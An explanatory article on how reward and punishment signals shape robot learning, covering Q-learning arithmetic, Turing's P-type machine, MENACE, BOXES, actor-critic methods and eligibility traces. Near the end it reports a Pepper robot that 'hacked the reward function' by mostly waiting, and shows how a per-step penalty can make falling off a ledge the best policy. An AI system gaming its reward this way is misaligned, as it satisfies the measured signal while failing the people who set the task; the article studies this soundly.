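# How Reward and Punishment Signals Shape What Robots Learn

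## What a reward signal is and how a robot learns from it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. After each action the machine receives a number, the reward signal, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that led to higher totals. A positive number is a reward and a negative one a punishment. The method suits tasks where engineers can tell a good result from a bad one but would struggle to write down the movements that produce it. For example, researchers have trained robots to walk by giving a reward at every moment in proportion to forward motion, as Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook. The comparison of such signals to pleasure and pain goes back at least to 1948, when the British mathematician Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a learning machine.

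A reward signal scores the action the robot took but doesn't show whether another action would have scored better. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, every training example comes with the correct answer. Sutton and Barto treat this as the most important difference between supervised and reinforcement learning, and it is why a robot that learns from rewards has to experiment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of the signal a critic because it only evaluates the action taken, whereas a teacher would supply the right one.

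Barto describes the learner in this theory as one component inside the robot, the part that handles reward-based learning. Everything else counts as its environment, including the floor, the walls, the robot's own motors and sensors, and whatever computes the reward. He prefers the term "reward signal" to "reward" because psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as food, and "reward signal" for what the brain's reward system produces in response.

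### Five cells, a ledge and a charger

In a simple example, a small robot moves along a strip of floor divided into five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts each attempt in cell 3. Cell 1 is a ledge, and if the robot enters it, it falls and receives a reward of −1. Cell 5 holds a charger, and reaching it gives a reward of +1. Either outcome ends the attempt. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

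The *state* is the robot's situation as the learner receives it, here the cell number. The *actions* are moving left and moving right. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the signal, which is −1 for entering cell 1, +1 for entering cell 5, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be a fixed table or a set of probabilities. An untrained robot might move left or right with equal probability in every cell. The best policy on this strip is to move right from every cell.

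A state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The cell number is enough for this, because moving right from cell 4 leads to the charger no matter how the robot got there. Real robots need more information in their states. For an arm that picks up objects and puts them down, Sutton and Barto suggest using the latest joint angles and velocities as the state and motor voltages as the actions. The reward might be +1 for each object placed, with a small negative amount for jerky movement. The reward is still a single number, even though the states and actions are long lists of numbers.

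### Adding up the future

The robot's objective is a high total over time, so a step that brings 0 now may still be the right one. The *return* is that total, and in most versions of the theory later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. If γ is 0.9, going straight from cell 3 to the charger has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that first moves left to cell 2 and then turns round needs four steps, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. Going straight over the ledge has a return of −0.9.

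Discounting makes the short route better. With γ at 1, both routes to the charger have a return of exactly 1, so the robot gains nothing by taking the shorter one. Sutton and Barto give students an exercise in which a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. After a while the robot shows no improvement, because any route that eventually gets out earns the same return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so moving left and moving right from cell 3 have the same return.

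The five-cell task is *episodic*, meaning that each attempt, or episode, ends and the robot goes back to the start. A *continuing* task has no natural end. An example is an office robot that collects empty cans and recharges itself for years. In a continuing task, a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit, but discounting keeps it finite. With discounting, a reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Some tasks can be treated either way. To train a cart to balance a pole, designers can give +1 for every step the pole stays up and end the episode when it falls, or they can let the task continue, give −1 at each fall and discount. Both methods encourage the cart to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

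A robot can't observe its full return until an episode ends, but it can use a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the return from a state or from taking a particular action in a state. The true value depends on the policy. If the robot flips a coin at every step, cell 3 has a value of exactly 0, because the ledge and the charger are equally near. If the robot always goes right, the same cell has a value of 0.9. Cell 4 gives no reward on entry but has a high value under any sensible policy. This difference between reward and value matters later for deciding what to count as a robot's goal.

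### The law of effect

The psychological source of reward learning in robots is the law of effect, a rule about animals that the American psychologist Thorndike described in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in that situation, and those accompanied or closely followed by discomfort become less likely. Stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Thorndike defined his terms by behaviour, describing a satisfying state of affairs as "one which the animal does nothing to avoid". Because this definition doesn't depend on the animal's inner life, the law is easy to apply to machines.

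The word "closely" matters in that rule because Thorndike thought a consequence had less effect the later it came. He imagined four boxes in which a door opens one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. He also wrote that an electric shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on it. The five-cell robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 brings 0, and the +1 arrives only on the next step, so a rule that strengthened only the action immediately before a reward would never strengthen the first move.

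In Thorndike's account, as the psychologist Eliot Hearst describes it, animals formed bonds between stimulus and response and did not come to "expect" anything. The algorithms that robots use today add anticipation through the value estimate, a prediction of future reward.

### Q-learning, step by step

Q-learning is one of the simplest such algorithms. It keeps a table with one value estimate, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The five-cell robot needs six entries, for two actions in each of cells 2, 3 and 4. After every step it changes one of them:

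Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s and a are the state the robot was in and the action it took.
- r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the new state. If the episode has ended, it is 0.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far the old estimate moves. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the new figure replaces the old one outright.

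The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*. It compares the old prediction with a slightly better informed one, which is the sum of the reward just received and the discounted prediction from the next state. The estimate rises when the error is positive, meaning things went better than predicted, and falls when they went worse.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the robot happens to go right twice. Its first step, from cell 3 to cell 4, earns a reward of 0, and every estimate for cell 4 is 0, so the error is 0 and no estimate changes. The second step reaches the charger. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the robot adds half of it to the estimate for moving right from cell 4, which rises to 0.5.

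In the second episode the robot makes the same two moves. The step from cell 3 again brings a reward of 0, but this time it leads to a cell whose better action has an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and moving right from cell 3 rises to 0.225. At the charger the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which lifts moving right from cell 4 to 0.75. If the robot keeps going right, the table fills in like this:

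| After episode | Moving right from cell 3 | Moving right from cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

Credit moves backwards from the charger, one cell per successful run. With a charger twenty steps away, it would take twenty straight runs to change the estimate for the first step. The first move in the second episode earned no reward, but its estimate rose because it led to a cell with a higher prediction. Barto writes that an increase in predicted return itself acts as a reward. He compares it to what psychologists call a secondary reinforcer, a stimulus that starts to work like food or pain after an animal has encountered them together often enough.

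The same arithmetic applies to the ledge. The first time the robot moves left from cell 2, the error is −1 and the estimate for that move drops to −0.5. After many falls, the estimate settles close to −1. Another fall then changes it very little, because the reward signal affects learning through the error, which is nearly zero once the prediction is close to the outcome.

Instead of learning one prediction from another, as the temporal-difference method does, the robot could wait for the end of each episode and update every step from the actual return. That would be quicker on the first run, because the return from cell 3 was 0.9, so the value of moving right from there would go straight to 0.45. But Sutton and Barto compared the two approaches on a strip much like this one, with five states, a start in the middle, random moves and +1 at the right-hand end only. Over 100 runs, the temporal-difference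 method was consistently closer to the true values.

Another of their examples suggests why. A learner sees eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends there with a reward of 0. The other seven start in B, and six of those end with a reward of 1. A method that averages whole returns values A at 0, because the only return seen from A is 0. Temporal-difference learning, run repeatedly over the same data until its estimates settle, values A at ¾, because A led straight to B and six of the eight episodes that passed through B ended with a reward of 1. That is the better prediction for the next episode, provided that the state holds everything relevant.

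### Exploration

None of this helps the robot learn about actions it never tries. After the second episode, the estimated value of moving right from cell 3 is 0.225, and the estimate for moving left is 0. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep going right. That works on this strip, but if the left end held a charger worth +5 instead of the ledge, the robot would never find it.

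*Exploration* means sometimes choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best. The usual method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 random problems, each a choice among ten actions with noisy rewards, over 1,000 steps. The learner that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of that action had given poor rewards, and it never tried it again. A learner that acted at random one time in ten usually found the best action, but it never chose it more than 91 per cent of the time, because it kept exploring when it had little left to learn.

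Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values for the best policy if several conditions hold. The rewards must stay within bounds, the learner must keep a separate table entry for each state and action, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace. (The fixed rate of 0.5 breaks that last condition, but it does no harm here because each move always has the same result.) The robot must also keep trying every action in every state forever, which includes driving off the ledge an unlimited number of times. This is one reason the theorem is only partly reassuring to a robot's owner.

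### What "pleasure" and "pain" refer to

Sutton and Barto liken high and low rewards to pleasure and pain, and values to a more farsighted judgement of how good a situation is. In the five-cell robot, "pain" is a −1 that lowers an estimate and "pleasure" is a +1 that raises one. The words describe what these numbers do in the update, which works the same way whether or not a machine feels anything.

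### Two meanings of "early"

Sutton and Barto trace trial-and-error machines back to 1933, when Thomas Ross built one that found its way through a simple maze and stored the path in the settings of its switches. In 1951, W. Grey Walter had a mechanical tortoise capable of a simple form of learning. A year later, Claude Shannon showed a maze-running mouse called Theseus, although its memory was in magnets and relays under the maze floor. Research on genuine trial-and-error learning then became rare for most of two decades, as interest moved to learning from labelled examples. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls submitting the thesis behind Q-learning in May 1989.

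The other meaning is early in one robot's training, which applies even to a robot switched on this morning. At that stage most of the table is still guesswork. Watkins and Dayan caution that early estimates may not accurately reflect the policy they define. After the five-cell robot's first trip to the charger, for example, five of its six estimates are still 0, including both of those for cell 3. Back at the start, it is equally likely to head towards the ledge or the charger, and the direction it takes determines what it learns next.

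## How feedback keeps some behaviours and discards others

A robot has *retained* a behaviour if its policy still selects that behaviour after the feedback that produced it has stopped. If engineers switch learning off at the end of training, the robot keeps every behaviour, good or bad, because its policy can no longer change. A robot that goes on learning can lose a behaviour in two ways, which psychologists call *extinction* and *reversal*. In extinction, the robot stops a behaviour once that behaviour is no longer rewarded. In reversal, the robot replaces a behaviour with another that the feedback now favours.

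How easily a machine keeps or discards a behaviour depends on what the feedback changes. In Turing's 1948 machine, feedback made entries in a table permanent or erased them. Later machines adjust numbers by small amounts, which is slower but much easier to undo.

### Turing's P-type machine

Turing described the P-type machine in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory. The machine moves among a fixed set of states. Each state has an external action and a control symbol, 0 or 1, that determines which state comes next. At the start, most control symbols are missing. When the machine reaches a state without one, it picks 0 or 1 at random, records the choice in its table as a tentative entry, and acts on it. The trainer has two signals. Pain cancels every tentative entry in the table, and pleasure makes them all permanent.

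Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, simplify Turing's own example to five states:

| State | Control symbol | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | 0, permanent | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
| 4 | none | A |
| 5 | 1, permanent | B |

To find the next state, double the number of the present one, add the control symbol, and take the remainder after dividing by 5. (A remainder of 0 stands for state 5.)

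Suppose the machine starts in state 2. It performs B and moves to state 4, where it performs A. State 4 has no control symbol, so the machine draws one at random and gets 0. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the machine moves to state 3. There it performs B, and the tentative 1 sends it back to state 2. It then keeps cycling through these three states, and the trainer sees B, A, B over and over.

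If the trainer wants a machine that only performs A, this is the moment for pain. Suppose the pain arrives while the machine is in state 3. The tentative entries for states 3 and 4 both disappear, and the machine has to draw again:

| State | Action | Control symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | draws 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | draws 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0, permanent | 4 |
| 4 | A | draws 1 | 4 |
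| 4 | A | 1, tentative | 4 |

The machine now stays in state 4 and repeats A. The trainer applies pleasure, the three new entries become permanent, and the table is complete. The machine will end up in state 4 whatever state it starts from.

Neither pain nor pleasure affects only the entry responsible for the outcome. Changing the symbol for state 4 would have been enough to break the cycle, but pain also erased the symbol for state 3. Pleasure then made the symbols for states 1 and 3 permanent, though the machine had only passed through those states before the signal came. In the run that Turing printed in his report, a pain stimulus also broke a repeating cycle.

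Turing then added an external memory to a P-type machine and, working on paper, trained it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. The training began with a long stretch of continuous pain. No guess can become permanent under those conditions, so the machine kept nothing from that stretch. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that the method demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer. Turing found it "perhaps a little disappointing" and admitted that it wasn't enough like teaching a child.

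According to Rouly in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, more than half a century passed before anyone reported building a P-type machine. Rouly's first experiment used simulated mice that had to find food in an enclosure by smell. A control group of 255 mice could smell the food and steer towards it but couldn't learn, and all of them died. Another 255 had P-type controllers. Most of these died too, a few did slightly better, and three were still alive after 20,000 movements, when Rouly ran out of time and stopped. The three survivors' tables showed that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

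Three of the 255 mice survived, little more than one per cent, which is thin support for the P-type rule. Rouly argues that chance can't explain the survivors, because the group's average lifetime was 2,870 movements with a standard deviation of 1,819. That calculation shows how much the three differed from the other mice, but not that Turing's rule was the cause. The contents of the survivors' tables are better evidence. Rouly also added a good deal to Turing's design, including a library of ready-made behaviours suited to a mouse, a definition of pleasure as the reduction of a drive such as hunger, and a queue that held sequences of behaviour until their outcome was known. He built a physical robot rodent on the same principles, which had to find a charging station before its battery ran out.

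### A separate record for each situation

Copeland and Proudfoot think Turing missed the idea of changing numerical weights in small steps, which later made training methods work. They contrast this with the "savage all-or-nothing shift" needed to train the B-type, a different machine in Turing's report. A P-type entry changes from blank to permanent just as abruptly.

Donald Michie's machine MENACE, which played noughts and crosses, used a cruder kind of number, a count of coloured beads (Michie, 1963). It had a box for each position in the game, and each colour of bead in a box stood for a possible move. MENACE chose a move by drawing a bead from the box for the current position. After the game, every box it had used gained or lost a bead of the colour drawn from it, depending on the result.

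Michie wanted the last moves of a game to change the most, because they had the most direct effect on the result. He therefore started with four beads of each colour in the boxes for MENACE's first move, three for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. In a first-move box with three colours, one extra bead raises the chance of drawing that colour from 4 in 12 to 5 in 13, or from 33 to 38 per cent. In a fourth-move box with three colours, it raises the chance from 33 to 50 per cent. Losing a bead has a much harsher effect there, because it removes the only bead of that colour. The box can then never play that move again, so it can't regain the bead.

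In 1968 Michie and Roger Chambers applied the same approach to a machine that moves. Their program, BOXES, had to balance a hinged pole on a cart by driving the cart left or right along a short track. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Recursive Least-Squares Methods* (2011) notes that the controller could only push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction. BOXES divided the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn into a few ranges each. Every combination of ranges was a "box" with its own record of how long the pole stayed up after a left push and after a right push.

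When the pole falls, the program updates the record for the push it used in each box that the cart passed through. The next time the cart enters one of those boxes, the program compares the records for the two pushes. *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart* describes a simplified version at the University of New South Wales, in which the program takes the push with the higher value and chooses at random if the values are equal.

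Suppose a box uses plain averages. It has tried left twice, and the pole stayed up for an average of 40 steps. It has tried right twice, for an average of 60, so it now pushes right. If the next attempt lasts only 15 steps, the average for right drops to 45, and the box still pushes right. After another 15-step attempt, the average drops to 37.5, and the box switches to left. If right had started with twenty good results, the box would have needed many more bad ones to switch.

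Michie (1982) later described BOXES as "a set of independently modifiable production rules". Because the boxes are independent, a box learns nothing from its neighbours, even those that cover almost the same pole angle. BOXES also learns only when the pole falls, so it learns less often as it gets better at balancing.

### A critic that learns

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) kept the pole, the cart and the division into boxes but changed what happens between falls. The only outside feedback is a failure signal, which is −1 when the pole tips too far or the cart hits the end of the track, and 0 otherwise. Learning is split between two small units.

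The first unit, now known as the *actor*, holds the policy as one number for each box. The higher the number, the more likely the actor is to push right rather than left, with some random noise so that it tries both. The second unit, the *critic*, holds a value estimate for each box. Since the only feedback is a punishment, these estimates are predictions of failure. The estimate is close to −1 for a box from which the pole usually falls soon, and near 0 for a safe one.

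At every step the critic turns the outside signal into a more useful one:

internal signal = r + γV(new box) − V(old box)

Here r is the failure signal, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is the discount factor. This is the temporal-difference error used in Q-learning, except that here it trains both the critic's estimates and the actor's policy.

Suppose the pole is leaning badly, in a box with an estimate of −0.6. The actor pushes right, and the pole swings into a safer box with an estimate of −0.2. The outside signal is 0. With γ at 0.9, the internal signal is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.42, so the actor becomes more likely to push right in that situation. If the pole had fallen instead, the internal signal would have been −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. The same fall from a box with an estimate of 0 would have given −1. The critic thus supplies rewards in a task that has none and reduces the punishment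 for failures it had already predicted.

In their simulations, the actor and critic balanced the pole for longer than BOXES did with the same number of attempts. This is partly because BOXES gets feedback only when the pole falls, whereas the critic can evaluate every push once it has useful estimates. It has none before the first fall, because they all start at 0 and the outside signal has also been 0.

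### Eligibility traces

By the time the pole falls, the push that caused the fall may be many steps in the past. BOXES deals with this by keeping a list of the boxes it has visited and the times of the visits. The 1983 design uses *eligibility traces*, which are temporary marks showing how recently the robot used each part of its policy. They work in three steps:

1. When the robot takes an action in a state, the trace for that pair rises to 1.
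2. At every later step the trace shrinks by a fixed factor.
3. Whenever an error arrives, each estimate moves by the learning rate times the error times its own trace.

In the previous section, the five-cell robot's first run to the charger changed only the estimate for the final move, which rose from 0 to 0.5. If the robot also keeps traces that shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step, and the learning rate is still 0.5, that run changes earlier estimates too. When the robot reaches the charger and the error is 1, the trace is 1 for moving right from cell 4 and 0.8 for moving right from cell 3. The first estimate still rises to 0.5, and the second rises to 0.4. With a charger twenty steps away, the opening move would have a trace of about 0.014, so it would receive a small share of the credit on the first run instead of having to wait until the twentieth.

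The drawback is that traces credit whatever happened recently, even if it had nothing to do with the reward. A robot among people does and sees a great deal in a few seconds, most of it irrelevant. Soltoggio, Lemme and colleagues (2013), in *Rare Neural Correlations Implement Robotic Conditioning with Delayed Rewards and Disturbances*, addressed this by making traces rare.

Their robot was the iCub, a humanoid 90 centimetres tall, controlled by a network of simulated neurons. A connection between two neurons receives a trace only when strong activity in one leads to strong activity in the other. Their learning rule adjusts its thresholds so that only about half a per cent of connections receive a trace each second. A reward then strengthens each connection in proportion to how much of its trace remains.

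Rare traces make it easier to identify which connection causes a reward. In one example, a network has 100,000 connections, and activity in one of them causes a reward one to three seconds later. If one per cent of connections receive a trace each second and traces last about three seconds, about 3,000 connections have a trace when the reward comes, and the reward strengthens all of them. At the next reward, a mostly different 3,000 have traces. Only about 90 connections will be strengthened both times by chance, and about three will be strengthened three times in a row. After four or five rewards, the connection that causes them is probably the only one that has been strengthened every time. If traces were ten times as common, too many irrelevant connections would grow strong, but if they were much rarer, learning would be more reliable but slower.

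In one experiment, people wandered in and out of the iCub's view, and a tutor touched its hand on each visit. After seven to nine touches, over about 20 minutes, the robot began to respond to the tutor on sight. In another experiment, the iCub had to choose from eight words to name an object's colour. The tutor touched its right hand after a correct answer, usually one to three seconds later, when both the object and the spoken word were gone. The robot started answering correctly after two or three rewarded answers. In simulation, the same network learned five colours within 30 minutes in all ten runs.

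The traces faded with a time constant of four seconds, so Soltoggio and colleagues put the longest usable delay at 10 to 12 seconds. A tutor can also go too fast. If the robot calls a yellow object "blue" and a second or two later correctly calls a red one "red", a touch then strengthens the right answer and, to a lesser degree, the wrong one.

Traces can't grow much longer without becoming less selective, so learning a long chain of behaviour requires something besides longer traces. Evans (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Neurally Controlled Robot Using Dopamine Modulated STDP*, simulated a robot that foraged for food. Its reward signal was simulated dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals in the brain, and its traces lasted about one second. Evans put the food inside containers, so the robot had to learn to approach containers even though only the food brought a reward.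 After entering a container, the robot took about 0.8 seconds on average to reach the food, which was near the limit of the traces. It still learned to approach containers in half of the trials.

Evans then let the sensor that detected a food container form its own connections to the dopamine neurons. After enough pairings with food, entering a container triggered dopamine by itself. The reward signal had moved to an earlier event, and the robot learned to approach containers in 96 per cent of trials.

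### What each mechanism can unlearn

A P-type machine can unlearn only what is still tentative. In the five-state example, once pleasure has made the table permanent, pain cannot stop the machine from repeating A. Extinction and reversal are both impossible, and a trainer who applies pleasure by mistake cannot undo it.

The iCub's connections can weaken as well as strengthen. Soltoggio and colleagues taught the robot to say "yellow" when it saw a yellow object, and then the tutor changed the correct answer to "orange". Each time the robot said "yellow", the tutor touched its left hand, which gave a punishment equal in size to the earlier reward and undid roughly as much as one reward had added. The robot therefore kept saying "yellow" for a while, then began to guess among colours again, and settled on "orange" once it tried that answer and the tutor rewarded it.

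How long it takes to reverse a learned answer depends on how many rewards came before, and an observer can't tell that from the robot's answers. The researchers estimated by eye that answers became reliable when one pathway was about 20 per cent stronger than competing pathways. Further rewards made no visible difference to behaviour, but they kept strengthening the pathway, which made the answer harder to reverse. In Q-learning, extra rewards have no effect once the reward prediction is accurate. The iCub's network makes no such prediction, so each reward strengthens the connection until it reaches its upper limit.

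Extinction in the iCub comes from a small negative signal that is always present. If the robot sees a familiar object and no reward follows, this signal slightly weakens the connections that still have a trace. Evans used the same mechanism in a robot that couldn't turn sharply. If this robot always steered towards food, it could end up circling a piece forever. With learning switched off, it never escaped in 20 trials. With learning on and a slightly negative background signal, it escaped every time, after 5.1 seconds on average, because the signal weakened unsuccessful behaviour. When Evans made the background signal slightly positive, it strengthened the circling instead, and the robot never escaped.

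In the 1983 pole-balancer, a signal of 0 can also preserve a behaviour, because it means the pole is still up, rather than that the robot has found nothing, as it would for one looking for a charger. While the pole stays up, the critic's negative estimates rise towards 0, and each small rise reinforces the push that came before it. This is what the designers would want, provided the failure signal still works.

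Evans also tested a sudden switch from reward to punishment. In 50 trials, the robot first learned to seek food and collected an average of 1,418 items in 1,000 seconds, against 269 for a robot that wandered at random. Evans then replaced the food with poison, which lowered the dopamine level. The robot stopped approaching it almost at once in every trial, because the connections that steered it towards the poison had their strongest traces just when the punishment arrived.

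But the robot went back to wandering and ran into poison only slightly less often than the random robot did. Evans attributes this to the lack of any reward for staying away. The punishment had removed the old behaviour but produced almost nothing to replace it. He suggests that a positive background signal might have taught avoidance but would also have brought back the endless circling.

Evans's robot could not unlearn its dopamine response to containers. If someone emptied every container after training, entering one would still trigger dopamine, which would keep rewarding the robot for approaching containers. Evans calls this the main limitation of his design. It occurs because the design never compares predicted reward with actual reward.

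The five-cell robot compares the reward it receives with its estimate. After long training, its estimate for moving right from cell 4 is 1. If someone then unplugs the charger, the reward on arrival is 0, so the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.5 after the first unrewarded trip and to 0.25 after the second.

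## Whether punishment is only negative reward

In the standard theory, rewards and punishments share one scale, and the same update rule learns from both. If a task never ends, the sign doesn't matter, because designers can add the same amount to every signal until none is negative without changing the best policy. But if the task can end, this addition can change the best policy to one where the robot goes over a ledge or never recharges.

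Some researchers also argue for treating punishment differently from reward. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the robot will choose well from the next step on, so a punishment has little effect on the estimates for much earlier steps. They propose adding a second set of estimates, learned only from punishment.

### Adding a constant

Suppose the office robot collects cans for years, receiving +1 for each can, −1 for each collision and 0 for any other step. Its designers then add 1 to every signal, so that a can brings 2, an ordinary step 1 and a collision 0. The robot no longer receives any punishment. But the extra 1 arrives at every step whatever the robot does, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it adds 10 to every return. An action that was better than another by 0.3 is still better by 0.3. A collision still brings the lowest signal, and the robot still learns to avoid it.

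In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this for any policy. Because every policy gains the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

The size of the numbers is just as arbitrary. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) shows that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A robot that gets +1 for a can and −1 for a collision has the same best policy as one that gets +100 and −100. A penalty of −1 is therefore mild or severe only relative to the other signals the robot can receive.

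These results apply to the best policy. While a robot is still learning, adding a constant c to every reward can change what it does. If every estimate starts at 0 and an ordinary step brings 1, the first action the robot tries gets an estimate above 0, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will repeat it. If an ordinary step brings −1 instead, the estimate for each action it tries falls below those of the untried actions, so it keeps trying new ones. Designers can cancel this effect by adding c/(1 − γ) to every starting estimate. The usual exploration rule then makes the same choices as before, because adding the same number to every estimate in a state doesn't affect those choices, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

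### Tasks that can end

The robot on the five-cell strip can end its task, by reaching the charger for +1 or by going over the ledge for −1. Suppose it is standing in cell 2, next to the ledge, and its designers change the signal for every step that doesn't end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, its options have these returns:

| Signal for each step that doesn't end the episode | Going to the charger | Going over the ledge | Moving about forever |
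|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.09 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | −1 | 2 |

A designer might give the robot a penalty of 1 per step to make it hurry. From cell 2, the charger is three steps away, so the return for going there is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09. Going over the ledge gives −1 and ends the penalties at once, so the best policy from cell 2 is to fall. Falling is best for any step penalty above about 0.95, or above about 1.06 if the penalty also applies to the final step. From cell 3, where the robot starts, the charger and the ledge are equally far away, so going to the charger is better whatever the penalty, and an engineer who watched only successful runs from there would never see the problem.

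A designer who gives the robot a reward of 0.2 per step, perhaps for staying upright, gets the opposite failure. Moving about forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The charger is worth only 1, even from cell 4, right beside it, so the robot never charges. Any reward above 0.1 per step has this effect.

A constant changes the best policy here because the policy determines how many times the robot receives it. Over n steps, a constant c adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return, an amount that depends on n. Designers can restore the original policy by replacing the constant on the final step with a lump sum of c/(1 − γ), added to that step's usual reward. The lump sum equals what the constant would have been worth if it had continued forever. With a charge of 1 per step, the lump sum is −10. From cell 2, the return is then −11 for the ledge and −9.19 for the charger, each 10 below its original value,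 so the robot goes to the charger again.

A constant added to the reward is the simplest kind of shaping reward, which designers add to speed up learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) traces the same failure in other shaping rewards to a term that depends on where the episode ends. The lump sum is one way to remove that term.

Engineers who train robots to navigate penalize them for taking time. In *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), a robot receives +10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and between −0.8 and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, 25 steps at the maximum penalty would total −20, enough to cancel the advantage of arriving over crashing immediately. The design reduces this danger by making the penalty depend on how the robot moves, with no penalty for driving straight at the target at full speed.

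*Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation* (2023) describes a robot that isn't penalized for taking time. It receives 200 for reaching its goal and −20 for a collision. If it does neither within 500 steps, the episode ends with a reward of 0. The limit stops the robot from wasting training time, and reaching the goal remains the best outcome because wandering brings no reward. On the five-cell strip, a limit like this wouldn't help a robot that receives 0.2 per step, because 500 such steps are still worth almost exactly 2.

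### How large a penalty should be

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) tested how the size of a penalty affects what a robot learns among people. They took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to a cafeteria, a reception area and common rooms for about four hours a day over 14 days. At each step, Pepper could wait, look towards someone, wave or offer a handshake. A touch sensor on its right hand detected whether anyone took it. A completed handshake earned +1, a failed one −0.1, and the other three actions 0.

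They then trained five networks that differed only in the penalty for a failed handshake, which was 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.5 or −1. With no penalty, the robot always tried to shake hands. With a penalty of −1, it was reluctant to try at all. A simple calculation shows why. If only the next reward counted, offering a hand would beat waiting whenever the chance of success was above p/(1 + p), where p is the size of the penalty:

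| Penalty for a failed handshake | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | any chance at all |
| −0.1 | 9% |
| −0.2 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −1 | 50% |

The real robot also took later rewards into account, so these thresholds are only approximate. They still show that the penalty sets how sure the robot has to be before it acts.

To find out which behaviour people would accept, the researchers showed three volunteers scenes that the robot hadn't seen in training, along with the action each network chose. The network with a penalty of −0.1 did best. The volunteers judged whether an action suited the situation, whereas the reward counted handshakes, so the best penalty was the one that made the reward agree most closely with their judgements.

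A later version of the robot avoided its penalty by doing very little. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018), a second network predicted whether the robot's next action would lead to a handshake, eye contact or a smile, and the reward depended on the accuracy of these predictions instead of on handshakes. The robot received +1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong and 0 otherwise. When the researchers raised the penalty to as much as −1, the robot mostly waited and occasionally looked at someone. Qureshi and colleagues write that it had "hacked the reward function". Waving or offering a hand can change what people are doing, which makes them harder to predict, so waiting was the safest way to avoid wrong predictions.

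The signal for partly right predictions also mattered. A strict version of the reward gave −0.1 for any mistake, and a kind version gave 0.8 or 0.9 when one or two predictions were right. Giving 0 for partly right predictions produced the most acceptable behaviour. Among the penalties for getting everything wrong, 0.1 again did best. This only weakly supports 0.1 as a general rule, because the researchers trained the later robot on the same 14 days of interactions and again relied on three volunteers. The right penalty depends on how often an attempt succeeds and how serious a failure is, and designers may not know either of these in a new setting.

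### Learning punishment separately

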